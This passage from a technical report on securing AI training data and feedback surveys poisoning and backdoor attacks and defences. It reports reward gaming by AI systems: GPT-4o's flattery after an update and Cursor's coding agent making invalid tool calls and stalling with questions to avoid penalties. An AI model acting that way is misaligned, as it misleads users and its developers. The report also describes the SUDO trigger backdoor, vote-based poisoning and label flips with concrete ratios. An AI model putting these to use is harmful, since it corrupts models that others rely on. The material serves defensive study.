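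There is little direct evidence of how well quarantine works. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar approach, comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier, but they didn't test it. Quarantine should help most with sites like Wikipedia, whose editors often remove vandalism quickly. It won't help if nobody notices the poison, or if the attacker owns the site and leaves the page unchanged.

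Waiting also makes the data older. A week's delay matters little on a monthly training schedule, but Cursor, which can update its coding agent every five hours, would lose most of the benefit of updating so quickly. Developers could quarantine public web pages and let corrections from known staff through sooner, though those corrections, like user ratings and paid labels, need their own checks.

### Testing the trained model

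If poisoned data passes every check, the developer can still look for its effects in the model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test how well this works. They assumed the tester has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

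Methods that search for the trigger by gradually adjusting a prompt never found it. They found other phrases that made the model misbehave, but they can find such phrases for clean models too. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranking them by effect found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. A real tester wouldn't know the trigger and can't try every possible phrase.

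No method reliably exposed every backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models had become easier to manipulate in general or gave odd results on a test of truthfulness, which could prompt a closer look. Most of their models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so backdoors planted with less poisoned data may well leave fewer signs.

Asking a model directly about its preferences can work when the change is always active. When Draganov and colleagues tried this, their judge reported that "something is off" in every test of a model with a constant pro-Reagan preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Because no one can guarantee that the data or the model is clean, Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop the harm even if nobody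 has found the poison.

The Chinese standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. Its assessment method requires a technical plan and inspection records, but sets no minimum detection rate. A provider could therefore comply with a method that misses most backdoors. A stricter test would have the provider plant several harmless backdoors in copies of its model and report how many a separate team found.

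## Feedback from users

Content checks work less well on ratings than on documents. A reviewer can compare a stated refund period with the retailer's policy, but a thumbs-up is an opinion, and the customer who gave it may be sincere. Developers therefore have to decide both which ratings to believe and how much any one person's opinion may change the model.

### From a click to a changed model

Suppose the retailer's assistant shows a customer two answers about a late refund. Answer A promises the money by tomorrow. Answer B says, correctly, that the bank needs five days. The reward model currently scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it predicts

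P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(−1) = 0.27

The customer picks A. The training software raises A's score and lowers B's, each by a small step size times 0.73, the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. With a step size of 0.1, A rises to 0.573, B falls to 1.427, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 0.30. Seven more votes for A put it ahead. In practice the software changes the reward model's parameters rather than individual scores, so each vote also raises the scores of other answers that resemble A.

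Votes for B move the scores in the opposite direction from votes for A. If training runs long enough, the predicted probability that a customer prefers A comes to equal A's share of the votes. With 60% of the votes, A's score ends up higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Six votes out of ten produce the same gap as 6,000 out of 10,000, so a handful of accounts can decide the outcome on a subject that few people rate.

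The main model then learns from these scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the assistant used to write A 10% of the time and B 90%, then with β = 0.1, A's small lead in score multiplies its odds by about 58, and the assistant now writes A about 86% of the time. Real training usually stops well before that point, but an answer preferred by a modest majority of voters can still become the one that nearly everyone gets.

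Most products show only one answer at a time, so users have no second answer to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled this in its chatbot, where users can add a heart to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They chose the replies so that 10% had hearts, about a hundred times the rate in real use.

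The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the reward for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
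| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells arose because people often add a heart to the last message of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model penalised some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

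### What one account can do

Users can't write training examples directly, but they can choose the prompts and vote on the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this may be enough to teach a model false information. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the reply if it gives the false one. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts.

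The researchers simulated the feedback instead of attacking a live product. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They also checked their results on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Before fine-tuning, Zephyr chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterward, it did so in 51% to 65%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

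Adding ordinary feedback didn't help much. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings were mostly about other things and so didn't counteract the false ones. This fits the idea that an attacker's influence depends on their share of the votes on a subject, since no honest user had voted on the imaginary animal. The same 100 votes should have much less effect on a subject that thousands of customers rate, although the experiments don't test this.

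Malicious ratings can also make a model choose a false statement from a list much more easily than they can make it volunteer one. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its normal answers, even after training on 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where after 200 malicious ratings the model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already write such code, and the ratings only had to make it more likely to do so.

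The training method matters too. The main experiments used KTO, which learns directly from single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers. This looks a good deal weaker than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They have told the major providers about the attack but didn't test a commercial system, which may have filters they couldn't examine. The experiments show that votes can teach a model facts and coding habits as well as tone, but not that 200 votes would make a leading chatbot tell everyone something false.

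The paper doesn't test a specific defence. One option is to discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt. This would catch the simplest form of the attack, but it would also remove honest ratings of proofreading and summaries.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against a related attack, in which someone reverses existing votes. In the models the paper analyses, the harm one reversed vote can do depends only on how different the two answers are. A developer can therefore calculate before training which comparisons would do the most harm if reversed, without knowing which ones were, and delete them or reduce their weight.

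They tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the votes reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential votes, deleting those comparisons reduced the distance between the resulting model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018 on a standard measure. Against an attacker with a particular goal, deletion improved on a simpler defence by only 9%. Deletion also removed 48,000 comparisons, most of them honest in the second case, and Yang and colleagues found that with fewer reversed votes this loss can outweigh the benefit. The retailer would be unwise to discard a large part of its ratings every month as a precaution against an attack.

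Users can also reward bad behaviour without trying to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for replies that broke its safety rules.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

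The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made several other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it gave no figures for how much each change contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

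The update's results on OpenAI's automatic tests before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. That response was a poor check, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win the same kind of approval.

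Users may not prefer flattery as clearly as the incident suggests. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 398 people one of four versions of the same model. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. The 398 people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the most flattering version higher than the ordinary one.

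In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of preference data. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who voted | All claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
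| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on public votes. The three groups judged different answers to different questions, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how ordinary users differ from recruited annotators. But a developer who looked only at the average would miss the problem, so it makes more sense to compare ratings on the claims that a good answer should correct.

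### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's models later developed a harmless but revealing habit of mentioning goblins. The cause was a reward that the company had designed, not users' votes, but the investigation shows which records a developer needs to trace any faulty reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes these steps:

1. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI counted its verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time.
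2. The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.
3. Using Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.
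4. OpenAI then tracked the words during training. They increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had instructions to be nerdy, so the habit had spread beyond the personality that the reward was for.
5. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also too common, but most of the frogs were legitimate.

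OpenAI attributes the last finding to a loop in which the reward made the model write about goblins, some of its answers went into the fine-tuning data, and training on those answers made it even more likely to mention goblins. The fourth step is good evidence that the habit spread. It is harder to tell how much the reused answers added, because OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or report a comparison without them.

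OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless the user's request clearly calls for it.

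### What a feedback record should contain

The second step required knowing which personality had produced each response, and the third required comparing scores from a particular reward. A record of each rating should have at least these fields.

| Field | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A pseudonym that stays the same for each user | Limiting one account's votes, and finding the others if one is malicious |
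| Model version | The checkpoint, standing instructions and chosen personality | Locating a habit in one part of the product |
| Outputs shown | The conversation, every answer on the screen, their order and the user's choice | Knowing what the preferred answer was better than |
| Time | When the model replied and when the user voted | Spotting sudden bursts of votes |
| Consent | The user's setting and the terms that applied, with any later withdrawal | Leaving the rating out of future training |
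| Reward version | Each reward model trained on the rating, and the reward settings in each run | Finding which reward favoured a bad habit |
| Weight in training | How often and how strongly each run used the rating, or why it left the rating out | Estimating how much influence the rating had |

The weight given to a reward in training is easy to overlook. Meta trained two versions of a model that differed only in the weight on the reward for heart reactions. One was cheerful, while the other sometimes said goodbye over and over.

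The reasons for leaving feedback out of training also matter. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor used to discard examples in which its coding agent had made an invalid request to a tool. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. A developer who kept only the feedback used in training would have no record of the first problem, and would need to know which version of the reward was in use to explain the second.

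If the retailer created pseudonyms by simply hashing customers' email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them too and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this. Anthropic protects users by removing the link between feedback and their IDs before using the feedback. However, a developer who removed every stable identifier could no longer tell whether 200 votes came from 200 people or from one. The developer could apply its per-user limits before removing the link, or keep a pseudonym and restrict who holds the key.

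### Limiting influence without losing good feedback

A cap on votes per account forces an attacker to get more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of rigging Chatbot Arena's public ranking of models. Without the part that applies only to anonymous rankings, it is

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action

where N is the number of votes the attacker needs, m is the cap, c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the price of each vote, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the attacker needs 200 votes and the retailer counts five per account, that means 40 accounts. With free email addresses they would cost almost nothing. If the retailer counts votes only from people who have bought something for at least $20, they would cost $800 before any returns.

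The cap also discards honest ratings. Suppose 9,900 of the retailer's customers give two ratings each and 100 enthusiasts give 102 each, for a total of 30,000. A cap of five ratings per account would keep 20,300 and discard nearly a third, all from the people who use the assistant most. The retailer could instead keep every rating but limit each account's total weight to that of five ratings. The data would still include the unusual problems in the enthusiasts' conversations, but no single person would have much influence.

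Because vote shares matter, the retailer could also ignore ratings on a subject until, say, 50 accounts have rated it. That would have stopped a single account from introducing the imaginary animal. But it would hold back complaints about rare problems, where the assistant may most need correcting.

Searching for unusual voters is less reliable. In the leaderboard study, this method could detect an attacker in Chatbot Arena's data who voted at random whenever the target model wasn't involved, but not one who voted according to the public ranking in those cases. Filtering out unusual voters may also remove honest people with unusual needs.

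If the retailer waits two weeks before using feedback, it may find that the customer who liked the promise of money by the next day has come back to complain. As with quarantined documents, waiting is a bigger disadvantage when a developer updates its model often. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the version they are currently training, because learning from an older version's behaviour is harder and more likely to reinforce a habit too much. An attacker can also get around the delay by voting two weeks earlier.

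Comparison with expert ratings addresses flattery more directly, because an expert can check whether the refund takes five days. The retailer should sample votes for comparison within each subject. If 200 of the 300 votes on one subject are false, ten random votes from that subject will almost certainly include a false one, while ten from all 30,000 will include one of them only about 6% of the time. But Han and colleagues point out that experts' priorities can differ from those of everyday users, and only the customer knows whether an explanation was clear enough to follow. It seems sensible to let experts overrule users on facts and safety, and to leave tone and clarity mostly to users. Paid raters also make mistakes, so their ratings need checking too.

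Finally, a developer can release an update to a small group first. This limits how many people a bad update reaches, but the group's ratings are a weak test. In Meta's trial, a million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline version, and the 9.7% improvement could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 19%. Ratings this sparse would not reveal a false answer on a rare subject. The retailer should therefore also run its list of questions with known answers, test the new version for flattery and check for words that have suddenly become common.

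After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would make similar changes. It would add tests for flattery, sometimes let users opt in to an early trial, and block a release over testers' doubts even when users' ratings were good. But people who volunteer for a trial may not be typical, and everyone else keeps rating the old version. If the retailer shows an update to 5% of its customers, it can expect about 1,500 ratings of the new version in the first month instead of 30,000.

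## Labels and judgments from paid raters

A developer has more control over paid raters than over customers. It can test them before they start, give them written instructions and have several of them judge the same answer. But developers often buy this work through other companies, and may know little about who did it or how.

### From the developer to the rater

*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that the Dutch research organisation SOMO found at least 30 data-work companies supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, and others run websites that hand out small tasks to a crowd. According to Tech Policy Press, the work often passes through several layers of outsourcing before it reaches a rater.

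凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows Katya, an out-of-work marketing writer. A recruiter's advert led her to Mercor, which sells training data. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for, and managers referred only to "the client".

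Developers keep secret who will use a system and for what, to protect trade secrets, but raters need some of this information to do the job well, because an answer that suits a lawyer may not suit a child. Secrecy can also hide uses that raters would object to. Dias cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a US military unit through Appen, a large data-work company.

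Instructions also change during a project. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives the example of raters who are told to label clothes that a person might wear and are left wondering whether suits of armour and swimming fins count. The rules grow more elaborate as developers refine their models, so two raters can label the same picture differently even though both followed the rules they were given.

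Working conditions can change too. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a rater on a contract for a leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. Labels from before and after the cut might look alike in a spreadsheet, but raters probably put less thought into the later ones.

Reporters have mostly interviewed raters, so we know less about what developers fail to learn from their suppliers. If the retailer orders 10,000 comparisons of two answers under a contract that requires only finished labels, it could receive little information about how the raters produced them.

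| Hand-over | What arrives | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater to subcontractor | "Answer B is better" | The rater's doubts, and any AI tool the rater used |
| Subcontractor to vendor | The choice and a worker number | The rater's qualifications and working time |
| Vendor to retailer | One label per comparison | Disagreements, reviewers' changes and the version of the instructions |

### What a rater's record should hold

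The retailer can't reconstruct these details later, so it has to ask for them in the contract and require the vendor to ask its own subcontractors.

| Field | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | A pseudonym that stays the same across batches, and the company that hired the rater | Finding everything else a bad rater labelled |
| Qualification | Languages, relevant training, and tests passed with their dates | Checking that a nurse judged the medical answers |
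| Instructions | A hash of the exact text the rater worked from | Relabelling only the items that an unclear rule affected |
| Time | When the rater opened and finished the item | Spotting rushed or exhausted work |
| Review | The original label, every change, and who made it | Distinguishing a rater's mistake from a reviewer's |
| Suggestion | Whether the screen showed a model's answer, which model gave it and what it was | Knowing whether the label is an independent judgment |

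The vendor can keep the list that connects pseudonyms to names, so the retailer never needs to hold it. The last field is easy to leave out because a label looks the same whether a rater chose it or accepted it.

### When a model suggests the label

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) tested how much suggested labels influence raters in an experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterward. In the main part, raters read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and decided which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled every excerpt. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

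| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and falls when the model gives labels that the majority of raters didn't give or misses labels that the majority did. GPT-4's labels were the same whether or not raters saw them, so its score improved only because raters who saw them gave labels closer to its own. Llama 3.1, an open model, gained slightly more when raters saw its suggestions, going from 0.44 to 0.79.

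The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided raters found four excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI didn't solve the problem, since the group that was told also fell within the 81–87% range. Ordinary attention checks wouldn't have revealed the problem, because raters failed 11.6% of the simple test questions with no significant difference between the groups. Raters who had seen suggestions also felt more confident. The suggestions didn't save time, although the groups that saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

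The experiment doesn't show that the labels got worse, because Schroeder and colleagues compared them with other raters' labels, not an expert's. The raters were also non-specialists working on a task with several defensible answers. A specialist whose task has one correct answer, such as a nurse checking a drug dose, may well be harder to influence.

Still, the result explains why a human's approval of a label is weak evidence that the label is right. Approval is informative only if the rater would have rejected a bad suggestion. Suppose a model suggests the right label 90% of the time, and a rater approves 95% of its right suggestions and 80% of its wrong ones. Then 91% of the approved labels are right, hardly better than the model alone. If the rater instead labels the items without seeing the suggestions, and matches 95% of the right ones but only 10% of the wrong ones, then 99% of the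 labels on which rater and model agree are right.

The retailer could hide the model's suggestions on a random 5% of items. If raters agree with the model much less often on those items, the other labels mostly reflect the model's suggestions rather than the raters' own judgment.

### Raters who use AI on their own

Raters can also consult a model without telling anyone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of online raters used language models for writing tasks. The estimate was made within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and the models and people's habits have changed a great deal since.

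Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it. These figures don't measure the share of workers who used AI, since one researcher may have seen a single case and another hundreds. The true share of affected projects is probably higher than 44%, because some use goes unnoticed.

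The 44 mostly identified AI-written answers by a typically AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, each of which 28 of them mentioned. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Nearly all had expected AI-written answers, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste. When they found such answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept at least some without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

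Raters' use of AI isn't always harmful. If the retailer wants a correct summary of its refund policy, it may not care who wrote the first draft. AI use matters much more for preference data, which a developer buys specifically to learn what people think. Writing style can't help detect it there, because the rater only clicks on an answer.

### What agreement between raters shows

The usual check on such labels is to have two people judge the same items and see how often they agree. Some agreement happens by luck, so statisticians subtract it. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

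κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 80. If each picks the first answer in a pair half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement beyond chance was 60% of the maximum possible.

If two raters each pick A 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 80% of items then gives a kappa of −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

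Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups, missing labels and rating scales. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) gives it as α = 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would have disagreed by luck alone. If D_o is 20% and D_e is 50%, alpha is also 0.6.

Neither number shows whether raters agree because they both looked carefully or because they both copied the same source. The next table assumes that a shared AI tool picks A half the time and that the raters agree on 80% of the items they judge themselves.

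| What the two raters do | Agreements in 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every item themselves | 80 | 0.6 |
| Copy the tool on half the items | 90 | 0.8 |
| Copy the tool on every item | 100 | 1.0 |

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, can rise when raters do less work. Two raters who secretly agree to always choose the longer answer would score a perfect 1.0. Suppose a third rater judges honestly and matches their labels on 75 of 100 items, for a kappa of 0.5 with each of them. A vendor that dismissed the rater who agreed least with colleagues would dismiss the only one who was judging the answers.

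He and colleagues tested whether agreement between raters can reveal that one of them is a machine. They replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and recalculated alpha. The model was statistically indistinguishable from a person on film ratings, but the test couldn't establish this for fact-checking.

### Scoring raters without known answers

A developer could mix in questions with known answers, but preferences often have none. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe a method that instead measures what a rater contributes beyond what a language model would have said. For a choice between two answers, it works roughly like this:

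1. The developer has a language model judge the same comparisons, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the comparisons by the model's choice, so that one group contains only those where the model chose A.
3. Within a group, it measures how often a rater agrees with a colleague on the same comparison.
4. It subtracts how often the rater's choice on one comparison matches the colleague's choice on a different one from the same group.
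5. It averages the results over the groups.

For example, in the group where the model chose A, two honest raters might each choose A on 70% of comparisons and agree with each other on 80%. Their choices on different comparisons match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so each scores the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the model always chooses A in this group. The copier matches an honest rater 70% of the time, both on the same comparison and on different ones, and so scores 0. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both cases and also score 0.

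Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats gave GPT-4's answers, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The method ranked a real rater above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of the mixtures of real raters and cheats, the method's rate was 77% or lower, while the alternatives fell to 45% or lower, which is worse than chance.

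The method depends on a good guess about which model the cheating raters use, because one model's answers only partly account for another's. It also can't reliably catch a rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. Raters who agree among themselves on a rule, such as choosing the longer answer, could still score well, though a developer that suspected this could group the comparisons by length too.

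Some real raters scored below the average cheat. They may have been cheating too, or they may have had harder questions. A low score is therefore a good reason to check a rater's work, but not to withhold their pay.

### Deliberately false preferences

A rater who wants to change the model's behaviour can do more damage than a lazy one. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated raters who wrote harmful requests, added the secret word "SUDO" and marked the more harmful answer as better. They aimed to produce a model that would obey any harmful request containing that word.

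Falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed the same even with 10% falsified, so a normal test would not have revealed the tampering. Carrying the effect over to the model that writes the answers required falsifying about 5% of the comparisons in models of up to 13 billion parameters, although less was enough with longer training or a single harmful topic.

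Five percent of that dataset is about 2,100 comparisons. The raters in Zhang and colleagues' preference data judged around 180 each, so a dozen people working at that rate could supply all 2,100. A small subcontractor might employ that many raters on one project. Records that listed only the raters' pseudonyms, without their employer's name, wouldn't show that they worked for the same company.

*GREAT* (2025) gives a similar range, citing earlier attacks that needed to corrupt only 1% to 5% of the preference data. More recently, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* trained models directly on preference pairs, 10% of them false, to make the models speak negatively about AI. The models learned to favour the false answers, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote, possibly because this kind of training rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, which it can do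 without becoming likely to write either. A developer should therefore test its reward model separately, since corruption can show up there before it is visible in the assistant.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated how many labels an attacker must reverse to produce a chosen result. In the simplified models they study, the number is at least

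‖g‖ / (2β)

where g is the push that honest data would exert on a model already behaving as the attacker wants, and β is the training setting that scales each comparison's effect. Each reversed label can cancel at most 2β of that push. If the push is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 reversals, and possibly many more. The paper also gives conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed. A developer with some data it trusts could use such results to estimate how much of its labelling it can safely give to one subcontractor, but nobody has proved them for full-size language models.

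The later defence by Yang and colleagues deletes the comparisons that would do most harm if reversed, but it requires the developer to guess the maximum number of false labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, while guessing too high makes the developer throw away good data. For paid labels, a sensible starting guess is the number that came from the largest single subcontractor, which the developer can find in rater records.

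### China's standard for annotation

China's market regulator, SAMR, covers labeling in detail in GB/T 45674-2025, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and is recommended, so it isn't binding by itself. It distinguishes ordinary labels, which teach a model to do tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid harmful answers.

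| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Platform | Regular security assessments, and logs detailed enough to trace how the data was processed |
| Instructions | Separate rules for ordinary and safety labels, including how to recognise wrong ones |
| Raters | Training and a test before starting, repeated regularly or after major rule changes |
| Roles | Labellers, reviewers, arbitrators for disputes, and supervisors; nobody both labels and reviews in the same task |
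| Corrections | For each one, the old and new content, who wrote each, and when |
| Ordinary labels | A human spot check of every batch, with relabelling of inaccurate content; illegal or unhealthy content means discarding the batch |
| Safety labels | At least one reviewer must approve every item; if more than 5% fail, the organiser discards the batch |

Requiring someone to review every safety label is the best protection here against an attack like Rando and Tramèr's. The false labels in that attack were plainly wrong, with or without the secret word, so an honest reviewer would probably object to them. The standard recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of the total. At that minimum, the retailer would have 1,800 safety labels among its 60,000 rater-written examples, and reviewing them at a minute each would take a manageable 30 hours.

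The standard requires the reviewer to be a different person from the rater, but not to work for a different company, and it doesn't mention subcontractors. Dishonest colleagues could therefore approve one another's labels. The standard also doesn't require any measure of agreement between raters.

Its treatment of AI assistance is weaker still. Labelling tools that use generative AI must comply with the relevant laws, but nobody has to record which suggestions a rater saw. A vendor could have a model suggest every label, one person accept them all and a second person approve them, and still meet the requirements on roles and review. The retailer could close much of this gap by having reviewers label a random sample of items before they see the model's suggestions or the first rater's choices.

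## Keeping training data and feedback confidential

To catch bad ratings and copied labels, the retailer would have to store whole conversations, a stable pseudonym for each customer, and each rater's working times and test results. A thief would want all of these. ETSI included the confidentiality of shared data and feedback in the scope of its 2021 report but left out data theft, which it considered a traditional cybersecurity problem. Although thieves mostly use traditional methods, training adds two problems. Researchers make many copies of the data, and the finished model can repeat parts of it to strangers.

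### What needs protecting, and from whom

| Material | What it can reveal | Who might see it without needing to |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations and ratings | Names, addresses, health, debts | Raters, engineers, other users of the trained model |
| Raters' records | Identity documents, pay, opinions on sensitive subjects | The developer, the vendor's other clients |
| Business records and staff corrections | Prices, contracts, internal policy | Suppliers, competitors |
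| Instructions, grading criteria and preference data | Which skills the developer is working on, and what it rewards | Competitors, and attackers planning false data |
| Lineage records | Who supplied what, when, and which models it trained | Anyone who can read the log |

Many of the people who see this material do so as part of their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said they could see users' private information. It described such human review as common in the industry.

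Grading criteria are sensitive because a competitor who obtains them can copy work that was expensive to produce, and a poisoner can use them to write bad examples that the reward model will score highly. But the retailer can't keep them completely secret, because raters need them for their work.

### The Mercor breach

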